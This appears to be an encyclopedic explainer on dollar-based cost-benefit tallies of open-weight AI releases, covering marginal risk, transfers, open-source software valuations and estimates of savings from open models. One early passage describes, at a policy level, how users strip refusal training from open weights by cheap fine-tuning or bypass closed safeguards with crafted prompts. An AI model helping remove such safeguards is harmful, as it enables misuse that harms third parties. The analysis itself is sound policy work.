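# Monetized cost-benefit analysis of open-weight model releases

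## What a cost-benefit tally of open weights tries to measure

A monetized cost-benefit analysis of an open-weight model release (a tally, for short) estimates, usually in dollars a year, what people gain and lose because a developer made an AI model's trained parameters public. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and people can use it only through a service whose operator can monitor and refuse that use. Developers have to choose between the two, and governments have to decide whether to leave that choice to them. A tally can inform both decisions by comparing the harms and benefits of a release in a single unit.

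### What people download

The download is a set of files containing the model's weights, the numerical values that it learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. This is the usual definition, given in the *Background* chapter of a July 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. Training is the expensive part, and leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts. Anyone who downloads the finished weights avoids that expense and needs only a machine to run them on, which may be a personal device for a small model or rented data-centre hardware for a large one.

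Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach licences that limit use. The G7 digital ministers (2026) have proposed a separate label, "Weights Available AI", for models with such licences. A licence can considerably affect the benefits in a tally, because honest firms follow its terms, but it has little effect on the harms. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that developers struggle to enforce usage restrictions and malicious users ignore them.

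Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, because anyone who has the files can pass them on. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which deters many casual misusers but doesn't remove the copies people already have. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party could control it. The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

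Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training is stored in the weights, so a user who has them can train the model a little further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on China, put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for a leading Chinese model. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the process sometimes takes minutes. Developers can make it harder by filtering dangerous material out of the data before training. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may weaken useful abilities. Users can also get around a closed model's safeguards with crafted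 prompts or by retraining it through the developer's own service, but the operator can still cut them off.

In return, users get control. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. Developers can adapt it to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Researchers can study its internal workings and repeat an experiment years later on the identical model, which they often cannot do with closed models because developers retire them. Price also matters. The House committees found that American firms adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and customizable and perform nearly as well as the best American systems. The committees took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool.

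### The formula

Written out, the tally is a subtraction:

**Net benefit = ΔB − Σᵢ (Δpᵢ × Dᵢ)**

ΔB is the marginal benefit, the value people get from the release beyond what they would have had without it. Economists usually measure it as consumer surplus, which is what users would have been willing to pay minus what they paid. Each i is a harm, such as fraud or a deliberate epidemic. Δpᵢ is how much the release changes the yearly probability of harm i, and Dᵢ is the damage in dollars if it happens. If a harm kills people, Dᵢ includes the deaths, which analysts price with the value of a statistical life, the amount a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Each term in the sum, Δpᵢ times Dᵢ, is the change in expected yearly damage from harm i. For a harm that happens thousands of times a year, Δpᵢ becomes the change in the expected number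 of cases.

Here is an invented release with two harms.

| Entry | Working | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Extra value to users | | +400 |
| Fraud | 10,000 more cases × $5,000 | −50 |
| Major cyberattack | probability up from 1.0% to 1.2%, × $100 billion | −200 |
| Net benefit | | +150 |

The release has a net benefit. Had the probability of the cyberattack risen to 1.4%, that line would be −400 and the release would have a net loss of $50 million. Costs and benefits are equal at a rise of 0.35 percentage points, the break-even value. Statisticians could not distinguish a rise of 0.2 points from one of 0.4 by observing events that happen about once a century.

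The formula also simplifies by holding the damage per incident fixed. If a release makes each fraud larger as well as more frequent, the analyst has to compare total expected damage with and without the release.

### Accounting rules

Both Δ terms depend on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the release. A developer would naturally compare the release with offering the same model only as a service. A government considering a general ban would compare a world with open-weight releases to a world without them. The counterfactual may also include a rival's model that is already public and almost as good. If, in the invented case, the rival's weights already give users and attackers nine-tenths of what the new model offers, every line shrinks to a tenth, and the net benefit falls from $150 million to $15 million.

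The rival may also arrive later. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If that lag holds, a developer who keeps one model closed delays attackers by about half a year. A single developer can treat the lag as fixed, but a government rule covering all developers would change it. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk from successive releases can accumulate into a large one. If ten releases each add 0.02 points to the chance of the cyberattack, they add 0.2 points in total, but an analyst who measures each release only against the previous one will miss that total.

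The tally should include only marginal effects, but it is easy to count totals by mistake. After the invented release, the expected damage from major cyberattacks is $1.2 billion a year, but it was already $1 billion before, so the release adds $200 million. Likewise, users might get $2 billion a year of value from the model, but a paid service would have given them $1.6 billion, so the release adds $400 million. Published figures for AI-related harm are usually totals. To use one, an analyst has to multiply it by the openness share, the fraction of the harm that would not have occurred had the weights stayed closed.

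A transfer moves money from one party to another without changing the total value available to society, so US agencies report transfers separately from costs and benefits. The research group Equitable Growth (2023) argues that officials are less likely to weigh effects on people when those effects sit in a separate part of the analysis. It gives the example of a 2019 proposal to restrict eligibility for food aid, in which billions of dollars in cuts appeared only as a transfer from recipients to the federal government. *Justifying Redistributive Regulations* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Eric Posner as saying that "all transfer regulations fail cost-benefit analysis". The payment nets out to zero, so the cost of administering it leaves a net loss.

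Counting the losses from fraud requires deciding whose gains count, which economists call the question of standing. Suppose that of the $5,000 lost in each hypothetical fraud, $4,000 goes to the thief and $1,000 is the victim's lost time and the bank's investigation. If the thief's gain counts, the $4,000 is a transfer, and the total cost of fraud falls from $50 million to $10 million, plus any time and equipment the thieves used up; otherwise it stays at $50 million. Counting everyone's gains shows how many resources fraud destroys, which is useful to know. But it also makes a wave of thefts look nearly harmless, and the law gives thieves no claim to what they take. Police and bank figures generally record what victims lost, so an analyst who copies them has already excluded the thief's gain, perhaps without realizing it.

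The result also depends on whether the tally includes effects abroad. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, agencies should focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report foreign effects separately, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023). A 2023 revision widened the scope, but the budget office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the older text, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. Under the 2003 rule, a theft by someone abroad counts as a full loss to the United States, even if the analyst would count a domestic thief's gain against the victim's loss.

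Some of the benefits are also transfers. When a firm drops a paid service for a free model, part of its saving is revenue that the service's owner loses. The House committees report that Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support while offering prices that American rivals struggle to match. A tally for US residents alone would count that subsidy as a gain, but a global tally would have to subtract its cost to China.

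Finally, one-off sums can't be added directly to yearly flows. Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks, a precedent that the House committees invoke for Chinese AI models. If that single payment were entered directly into the invented table, it would outweigh every other line. It is equivalent to $150 million a year in perpetuity at 3 percent interest, or $350 million at 7 percent, so the choice of rate alone could reverse the sign of a close result. Probabilities also need to be converted to yearly figures, since a 2 percent chance of disaster over ten years is roughly 0.2 percent a year.

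### The marginal-risk framework

The counterfactual question entered the debate on open weights largely through a February 2024 position paper by Kapoor and colleagues. They define marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. Their framework has six steps. An analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. In the formula, the early steps set the baseline probability and the later ones estimate Δp.

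Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, from spear-phishing to biological weapons. Six of the seven were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues held that these studies could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. Δp may still be above zero where a study did not measure it.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses marginal risk in two cases and reaches different conclusions. It judges the risk considerable for sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, because people with no expertise could use open image models tailored to a particular victim. It judges the risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, having found no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models.

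The cyber judgement is now dated. The House committees cite an American developer's report in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also cite public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks that autumn used a tool running on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The breaches are evidence that the model was used, but estimating Δp also requires knowing whether the attacker would have done as well with a closed model or with no model.

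Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework cannot settle a release decision, because it includes no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and leaves out the opportunity cost of keeping a model closed. A cost-benefit tally is an attempt to do that weighing.

### What official bodies have published

NTIA adopted the marginal approach in its July 2024 report, written under a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked. It counted a risk or benefit only if it differed between open and closed versions of large general-purpose models, exceeded what smaller models or other technologies such as search engines already produce, and came from future releases that would add to the effects of weights already in circulation. NTIA conceded that current evidence could hardly establish all of this, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. Evidence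 strong enough to justify restricting a model's release might therefore arrive only after the model is out. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* called quantifying the marginal effects "extremely difficult" and recommended that the government monitor the models and build up evidence. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* argued that monitoring would keep the benefits of openness while giving the government time to develop staff and knowledge.

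In their section on open weights, written in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put no monetary value on the benefits or the risks. The closest they come to a verdict is saying that, for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits "may outweigh" the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. For more capable models, they advise developers to evaluate the risks before release, including with the safeguards removed. They describe estimates of marginal risk as complex and dependent on context.

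No government appears to have published a monetized analysis of open-weight releases, although the impact assessments that accompany UK and EU legislation may be an exception. Existing work tends to cover only one side of the tally. The G7 ministers affirmed in May 2026 that open-weight models can raise gross domestic product, and left the scoping of some risks to future work. They relied on the OECD discussion paper *Benefits of AI openness*, which covers only benefits. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the paper finds a positive association between open-source AI activity and economic growth across 33 countries, measuring openness by contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub. A correlation between programming activity and growth does not establish the marginal effect of releasing a set of weights.

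If federal officials weighed the costs and benefits of open weights, they have not done so publicly. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that the administration's voluntary review of advanced models would exclude open ones. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, noted that the administration had still not made the framework public by mid-October. Governments do estimate the cost of AI rules when they write them. California commissioned economists to estimate the cost of its new privacy and automated-decision rules, and AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* examines that estimate. Exempting open models from a voluntary review does not require anyone to produce a comparable estimate for open weights.

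## The value of open-source software and how it was estimated

Few economists have measured what people gain from open model weights, so writers often borrow figures for open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. In *Beyond the Binary*, a policy paper on open-weight models, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that studies of the models' economic impact are limited and infer a possible value from two software estimates. The best-known software figures come from three studies and describe four quite different situations.

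| Figure | Situation | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| $4.15 billion | Programmers rewrite the widely used packages once | One-off |
| $8.8 trillion | Every firm rewrites each package it uses | One-off |
| €65–95 billion | Contributions to open source from the EU rise by 10 percent | Yearly |
| 2.2% of gross domestic product (GDP) | No country contributes any open-source code | Yearly, in the long run |

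### Pricing code that nobody buys

Economists usually value a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold. Open-source software mostly has a price of zero, and nobody has to report using it. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) instead uses the labour cost of rewriting the code as the price and the number of firms using it as the quantity. It is a Harvard Business School working paper sponsored by the Linux Foundation, an industry body for open source. Earlier researchers had estimated both numbers only for web servers, which anyone can count from outside the firms that run them. *Public property as an economic factor* (Hoffmann, 2025) cites US estimates of $2 billion for the Apache server in 2012 and $4.5 billion for Apache and its rival nginx together in 2018.

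The count of users comes from two datasets. OpenSSF's *Census II of Free and Open Source Software* pooled more than half a million observations of open-source libraries (ready-made components that programmers build into their programs) at thousands of companies. Firms that scan their customers' code supplied the observations. The other dataset, BuiltWith, holds scans of nearly nine million websites and the technology behind them, according to the technology news site The Stack. *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source* points out that only 18 packages appear in both datasets. The study therefore needed both to cover code inside products and code on websites.

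Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou priced a package by counting its lines of code and putting the count into COCOMO II, a standard model that converts program size into hours of work. They multiplied the hours by programmers' pay, using salary data from the 30 countries with the most users on GitHub, as Heise's *Harvard study* reports. In the simplest early version of COCOMO, the effort in person-months is 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05. The exponent is slightly above one because large programs take more work per line than small ones. A library of 10,000 lines would take about 27 person-months and, at an invented wage of $5,000 a month, cost $135,000 to write.

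Now suppose that five firms use this library. Writing it once costs $135,000, but if each firm had to write its own version, the five would spend $675,000. The second figure is five times the first simply because there are five firms. With 2,000 firms it would be $270 million. For many packages, where package j costs cⱼ to write and nⱼ firms use it, the two totals are:

**Cost of writing everything once = Σⱼ cⱼ**

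**Cost if every firm writes its own = Σⱼ (cⱼ × nⱼ)**

The study's totals are $4.15 billion and $8.8 trillion. The second is about 2,100 times the first, and this ratio is the average number of firms using a package, with expensive packages weighted more heavily. The difference between the totals therefore comes entirely from counting users and doesn't measure how useful the software is to any of them.

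Code written in Go accounts for more than half of the larger total. Heise reports that this code would cost about $803 million to write once, a fifth of the $4.15 billion for all the software, but more than $5 trillion if every user had to write it separately. That implies that the average dollar's worth of Go code is used by over 6,000 firms. Python, the second most popular language on GitHub, accounts for only $55 million of the cost of writing everything once. An error in the usage data for a few widely used Go packages could change the larger total by trillions of dollars.

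Both totals are also proportional to the assumed wage, so halving it would halve them. The larger total ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion across the paper's assumptions, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026) in *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*. The whole range assumes that every firm would write its own code.

### Would every firm rebuild alone?

Chad Whitacre, who ran the open-source programme at the software company Sentry, thinks most firms would buy software rather than build it if they could no longer get it free (*Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, 2024). In a forum post, he gives the example of curl, a small program for transferring data that probably tens of thousands of companies use. Without open source, one company would presumably write curl and sell it to the rest.

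In the invented case with 2,000 firms, suppose a vendor writes the library for $135,000 and charges each firm $10,000. The firms pay $20 million in total, instead of the $270 million they would spend if each wrote its own copy. Nearly all of the $20 million is a transfer to the vendor. Society loses the $135,000 of programming work, the cost of selling and licensing, and the value of the library to any firm that would have used it free but won't pay $10,000. The same library could therefore be valued at $270 million, $20 million or not much more than $135,000, depending on the counterfactual and on whether the vendor's gain counts.

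Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated in an appendix the case in which vendors would write the software and sell it to firms. Whitacre reports their result as $177 million, about one fifty-thousandth of $8.8 trillion, and concludes that firms would spend hardly any more on software if open source did not exist. That conclusion is too strong, because writing the code once would cost $4.15 billion, which vendors would have to recover from their customers, and a vendor without competitors could charge much more than its costs.

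According to the paper, the labour-cost method is preferable because the vendor method needs more assumptions than the data can support. This is a fair reason to distrust the appendix figure, but it doesn't make it more likely that thousands of firms would each write their own version of curl. Whitacre emailed this objection to all three economists, and noted at the time that Nagle had not answered him on social media. A year later, Hoffmann repeated the $8.8 trillion figure and described it as what firms would spend if they had to buy or develop the software themselves, although the calculation includes only development costs.

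A rough estimate of the labour required supports Whitacre's doubt. At an illustrative wage of $50,000 a year, $8.8 trillion pays for 176 million years of programmers' work. GitHub had about 32 million users in 2018, so all of them would have had to work full-time for more than five years. Long before that, wages would have risen sharply and firms would have given up on much of the software. When a free package disappears, a firm loses at most the cost of rebuilding it, because the firm will rebuild, buy a substitute or do without, whichever is cheapest.

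The $8.8 trillion estimate may also be too low. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou say they underestimate the value because their data leave out operating systems, a large omission given how many of the world's servers run Linux. Their method also counts only the cost of writing code. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) criticizes valuations based on lines of code for ignoring maintenance and non-technical work. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a February 2024 column carried by TechCentral, adds that free software forces commercial producers to lower their prices. Buyers gain from this, but most of their gain is a transfer from sellers. The net gain to society comes from the additional customers who can now afford the product.

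Another weakness of replacement cost as a measure of value is that it falls when programming gets cheaper. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) examines whether AI coding agents will make it cheap enough for firms to build tools that they now buy. If an agent can rewrite a library for a tenth of the old labour cost, the library's replacement value drops by nine-tenths, although the firms using it are no worse off. Some costs would remain, since someone would still have to choose, adapt, verify and maintain the code.

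Finally, the $8.8 trillion is a one-off sum. The paper's claim that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source comes from adding this sum to the $3.4 trillion they spent in 2020. That would make sense only if firms did all the rebuilding in a single year. At interest rates of 3 to 7 percent, $8.8 trillion is equivalent to between $264 billion and $616 billion a year.

### Estimates from economic growth

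Another way to value open source is to ask whether countries produce more when there is more of it. Blind, Böhm and colleagues (2021) did this with data for 2000 to 2018 in *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence*, a study for the European Commission. They used a production function, an equation that relates a country's output to its capital, labour and stock of knowledge, and added the number of commits (saved changes to a program's code) on GitHub. Because the equation is in logarithms, each coefficient is an elasticity, the percentage change in GDP associated with a 1 percent change in that factor.

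For EU countries, the elasticity of GDP was 0.04 for commits and 0.06 for the number of contributors. A 10 percent rise in commits, roughly the increase between 2017 and 2018, is therefore associated with 0.4 percent more GDP, or about €63 billion a year based on the EU's 2018 GDP of €15,900 billion. The same rise in contributors corresponds to 0.6 percent, or €95 billion. The published range is €65 billion to €95 billion, with the lower figure rounded up.

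So the range is an estimate of what 10% more contributions would add, not of open source's total value to Europe. The study's abstract obscures this by presenting €65–95 billion as the result of about €1 billion that companies in the EU invested in 2018. The European Commission's *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021) repeats the claim, and OpenForum Europe's *The Impact of Open Source on the EU Economy* (2022) gives both interpretations within a few lines. Dividing the range by that investment gives a return of at least 65 to 1, but Blind and colleagues' own cumulative ratio of benefits to costs is slightly above 4 to 1 once they include contributors' hardware and other capital. In the debate on open weights, *Beyond the Binary* describes the range as the yearly contribution of "broader open science initiatives".

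The regression that yields a coefficient of 0.04 for commits also yields −0.93 for research spending in the rest of the world, which is another reason for caution. Taken literally, the second figure means that if other countries raised their research budgets by 10 percent, a European country's GDP would fall by about 9 percent. Blind and colleagues attribute the negative sign to foreign competition, but an effect this large is hard to believe. Commits, research spending and GDP all grew over these years, so the regression may not correctly separate the effects of commits and research spending on GDP.

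The 2.2 percent figure comes from *Estimating the GDP effect of Open Source Software and its complementarities* (Blind and Schubert, 2023), a later paper by two of the same researchers. They used much the same data and model for 32 countries, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. They estimated an elasticity of 0.049 for commits from the rest of the world and −0.027 for a country's own commits. They attribute the negative effect to a country paying its programmers to write code that everyone else can then use free, and say it disappears in large countries, which keep more of the benefit at home. If nobody contributed, the average country would lose 4.9 percent of GDP from the missing foreign commits but avoid the 2.7 percent loss from its own, leaving it 2.2 percent poorer.

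This last step applies the equation well beyond the range of the data. An elasticity describes the effect of small changes. Under the fitted equation, halving commits everywhere would lower GDP by about 1.5 percent (0.5^0.022 is 0.985), cutting them by 99 percent would lower it by almost 10 percent, and eliminating them would reduce it to zero. Blind and Schubert arrive at 2.2 percent by multiplying the elasticities by 100 percent, which treats the relationship as linear all the way to zero commits.

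The net effect is also smaller in most of their checks. It is 0.8 percent for EU countries alone. Adding the same two coefficients gives 1.0 percent when the data start with GitHub's launch in 2008, and 0.9 or 1.5 percent with instrumental variables, a technique for separating cause from correlation. CIRCLE (2023), an innovation research centre at Lund University, nevertheless applied 2.2 percent to the EU and arrived at about $400 billion a year. The EU-only result of 0.8 percent would have given about $145 billion.

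Blind and Schubert acknowledge that they may have credited open source with the effects of factors they left out, such as scientific publications and technical standards. They could link only about half of GitHub accounts to a country, and they don't know how much of the code anyone uses. Even a perfect estimate would measure effects on GDP, not consumer surplus, so it would count the time a free program saves its users only if they produce more as a result.

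### What carries over to model weights

Like open-source code, model weights cost almost nothing to copy, and the developer can't see who uses them. Assuming that every user would rebuild is even less realistic for weights than for code. Suppose that 1,000 firms use an open model that cost $200 million to train. Its value under the every-firm-rebuilds method would be $200 billion, but hardly any of those firms would train a replacement. Most would pay for a closed model, switch to an older open one or drop the project.

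The main reason not to apply the $8.8 trillion method to open-weight models is that they have close paid substitutes. Some open-source packages have no commercial equivalent, as Blind and Schubert say of the machine-learning tools TensorFlow and Keras. But a firm that loses access to an open-weight model can usually buy something similar the same day, so it loses only the difference in cost plus the value it placed on controlling the weights. Nagle himself takes this approach to AI models. In GW OSPO's *Frank Nagle* (2025), an interview by George Washington University's open-source office, he said that companies could save about $25 billion by switching from closed models to open ones.

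An estimate of that saving also has to subtract the cost of running the model. Open-source code is not free to use either. In a Linux Foundation survey that Wladawsky-Berger describes, the average organization maintained 86 modified copies of open-source components, each needing about 60 hours of work per release. But a library usually costs very little to run once installed, whereas a large model needs expensive hardware for every answer it produces. If a firm replaces a closed service costing $100,000 a year with an open model that needs $60,000 of hardware and staff time, it gains $40,000, but the replacement-cost method leaves out the $60,000.

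Weights also lose their value faster than software libraries. A good library can stay in use for decades with maintenance, so it makes some sense to spread its cost over many years, but developers replace leading models within months. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were general-purpose models less than a year old, according to Özcan and colleagues. If a model with a replacement cost of $200 million is useful for only one year, the whole cost falls in that year. Spreading the same sum over an endless future at 7 percent interest would make it $14 million a year.

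The growth estimates transfer even less well to model weights. They are based on GitHub commits up to 2018, before any of today's large open-weight models were released, and a file of weights can't sensibly be converted into a number of commits. They also measure the effect of the whole pool of open-source code, not of a single release or policy. The finding most relevant to weights may be the negative effect of a country's own contributions. If that effect is real, a small country could lose by releasing a model even when the world gains, and a cost-benefit analysis limited to that country's residents would then show a net loss.

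## The value of open-weight models

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) is the source of the saving of about $25 billion that Nagle mentioned in his interview. It compares what firms pay for closed models with the price of open models that do better on standard tests. This avoids the main weakness of the replacement-cost estimates, because a firm buying AI really can choose between the two. But the result, $24.8 billion for 2025, is money that users could have saved and did not. The paper estimates that open models were actually saving users far less, between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year.

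### How Nagle and Yue reached $24.8 billion

Their data come from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models through one connection. Customers pay by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. OpenRouter passes on each provider's price and adds a 5.5 percent fee. It also publishes how heavily people use each model. It handles about 1 percent of the market for this kind of access. That market excludes chatbot subscriptions and image models, and the data do not cover models that firms run on their own machines.

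From May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter and earned 96 percent of the revenue. That summer customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, or 87 percent less. The open models averaged about 90 percent of the closed models' score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2025, an open model took 13 weeks on average to match the best closed model on that test, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

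For each of 14 weeks that summer, Nagle and Yue took every closed model in use and looked for an open model that was cheaper and had a higher test score. One of their examples is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which cost $2.00 per million tokens and scored 0.67 on GPQA. Qwen 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, cost $0.18 and scored 0.75. Where they found such a match, they moved all of the closed model's use to the open one:

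**Saving = Σ tokens × (closed price − open price)**

A customer who sent 10 billion tokens to GPT-4.1 would have paid $20,000. Sending them to Qwen instead would have cost $1,800, saving $18,200.

Nagle and Yue repeated the exercise with four different tests. When several open models qualified, they reported separate results for choosing the best performer, the cheapest, and the one with the best ratio of performance to price. On average, 92 percent of the closed models had a cheaper and higher-scoring open alternative. Customers spent $49 million on the platform in those 14 weeks and could have saved between $27.8 million and $37.8 million. Over a full year, the savings would be $104 million to $146 million, or 57 to 80 percent of the platform's revenue.

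Nagle and Yue then applied the same percentages to the whole market. Nobody publishes its size, so they made three estimates, based on a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue. The first three rows of the table show their results, and the other rows show the results of applying their percentages to smaller estimates of the market's size.

| Basis for the size of the market | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Saving at 57.4% | Saving at 70.6% | Saving at 80.0% |
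|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo's mid-year figures, exponential growth | 35.1 | 20.1 | **24.8** | 28.1 |
| Google's token counts | 42.7 | 24.5 | 30.2 | 34.2 |
| OpenAI's revenue | 60.4 | 34.7 | 42.6 | 48.3 |
| Menlo's mid-year figures, power-law growth | 24.9 | 14.3 | 17.6 | 19.9 |
| Menlo's mid-year figures, straight-line growth | 21.2 | 12.2 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| Menlo's year-end figure | 12.5 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 10.0 |

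The preferred estimate of a $24.8 billion saving depends heavily on a forecast for the second half of 2025. Nagle and Yue took Menlo's figures to mean that firms spent $3.5 billion in all of 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first six months of 2025. An exponential curve through those two totals gives another $26.7 billion for the rest of the year. When the year ended, Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025) put full-year spending on access to models at $12.5 billion, about half the preferred estimate of the saving.

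Nagle and Yue had some reason to read the mid-year figure as they did. Menlo Ventures' press release, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), stated that spending in the first six months had already more than doubled the total for 2024. If so, firms must have spent only $4.1 billion in the second half, about half as much as in the first, despite a boom. The $8.4 billion was more likely an annual rate. If that rate rose from $3.5 billion in January to $8.4 billion in July and kept growing at the same pace, spending for the year would total about $9.5 billion, much nearer to Menlo's final count.

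The world market may still have been well above $12.5 billion. Menlo surveyed decision-makers in the United States, and Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, interprets its total for AI spending as covering only that country. Dubach also found that four widely cited figures for business revenue from AI in 2025 differed by a factor of 40. Nagle and Yue describe their own market sizes as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

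### Why users did not switch

Nagle and Yue counted an open model as better if it had a higher score and a lower price, but customers also care about other things. A closed model may be more reliable or make fewer errors in a particular firm's work. The firm may have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit one model, or may want a large supplier that it can sue. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the $25 billion estimate excludes switching costs, which Nagle expects to be significant in the short run.

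Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for a closed model and could pay $30,000 for an open one. Moving its software would cost $50,000, and the firm values the closed service's reliability at $40,000 a year. Switching would lose the firm $20,000 in the first year, although under Nagle and Yue's method its forgone savings would be $70,000. In later years it would gain $30,000 a year, unless it had to move again when a newer model came out.

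Some users are mistaken about the risks of open models. Nagle and Yue met organizations that believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors. Some also feared that foreign operatives could intercept queries to a foreign-trained model, even one hosted locally. Other users may not know that a cheaper model exists. Better information could help these users save money, but Nagle and Yue could not separate their share of the $24.8 billion from the share that reflects sensible preferences. They describe the total as the implicit value that customers place on everything except price and test scores. On that interpretation, much of it measures the advantages of closed models.

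The estimate also assumes that an open model would use the same number of tokens as a closed model to finish a job. If Qwen needed three times as many tokens as GPT-4.1, its cost for the same job would rise from 9 to 27 percent of GPT-4.1's. Users could also have had some of the savings without open weights, since Nagle and Yue acknowledge that many customers could have moved to a newer closed model that was better and cheaper than the one they were using.

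### What open models save their users now

For the smaller estimate, Nagle and Yue assumed that everyone using an open model would switch to the cheapest closed model with an equal or better score. As in the vendor version of the $8.8 trillion software estimate, users buy a substitute instead of building one. On OpenRouter, these users would pay roughly $2 million to $6 million more a year, or 1.0 to 3.5 percent of the platform's revenue. The same percentages give $350 million to $1.23 billion in a $35.1 billion market, and $125 million to $440 million in a $12.5 billion market.

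A cost-benefit analysis needs this second kind of estimate, which compares the present with a world without the open weights. The $24.8 billion saving is instead the difference between two worlds in which the weights are public and only users' choices differ. Releasing a model would not produce that saving by itself, so it should not be counted as a benefit of release.

The current saving is small partly because open models handled only a fifth of the tokens. Closed developers also sell cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, which often cost less than open models with similar scores. Nagle and Yue also considered the removal of all open models at once, as under a general ban. The saving from a single release would usually be smaller still, because most users could move to another open model.

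Even as an estimate for open models as a group, $350 million to $1.23 billion leaves out several benefits:

- **Local use.** Nagle and Yue could not see models that people run on their own hardware. Some of these users may value privacy far more than a lower price per token.
- **Fine-tuning.** They excluded models that users had trained further for a particular task. According to Menlo Ventures, the maker of Cursor built its internal model on Qwen.
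- **Research.** Open weights let researchers discover things that other people use, and those people may never pay for a token of the original model. Nagle and Yue think that such spillovers, together with fine-tuning, could be worth more than the savings they measured.
- **Pressure on closed prices.** Closed developers might charge more if they had no open competitors. On $12.5 billion of spending, mostly on closed models, a 10 percent rise would cost users over $1 billion a year, about as much as the top of the published range.

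Evidence on the last point is thin. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of the same platform, found that closed developers rarely change a model's price after launch. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Open rivals may still have influenced those launch prices, or encouraged closed developers to offer small, cheap models, but prices alone cannot show what would have happened without open competition.

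Investors' reactions could in principle capture some of the wider effects. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields on government and corporate bonds moved differently around open and closed releases. This suggests investors expect the two to have different economic consequences, but it doesn't put a dollar value on a release.

At least one of the omissions makes the estimate too high. If open models disappeared, some users would cut back or give up on a task instead of paying more for a closed model, so they would lose less than the full price increase. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a job on an open model, the closed substitute costs $200, and the job is worth $130 to the customer. Without the open model, the customer would drop the job and lose $30, but Nagle and Yue's method would count a loss of $100.

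### How much people use open models

The saving also depends on open models' market share, for which published figures differ. Nagle and Yue found that open models handled between 15 and 30 percent of OpenRouter's tokens each week from May to September 2025. Demirer and colleagues put the share at 25 percent in January 2025, 45 percent in August and 25 percent again in December, yet in their introduction they describe it as consistently below 30 percent. They attribute the autumn decline partly to Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model from xAI that became popular with programmers.

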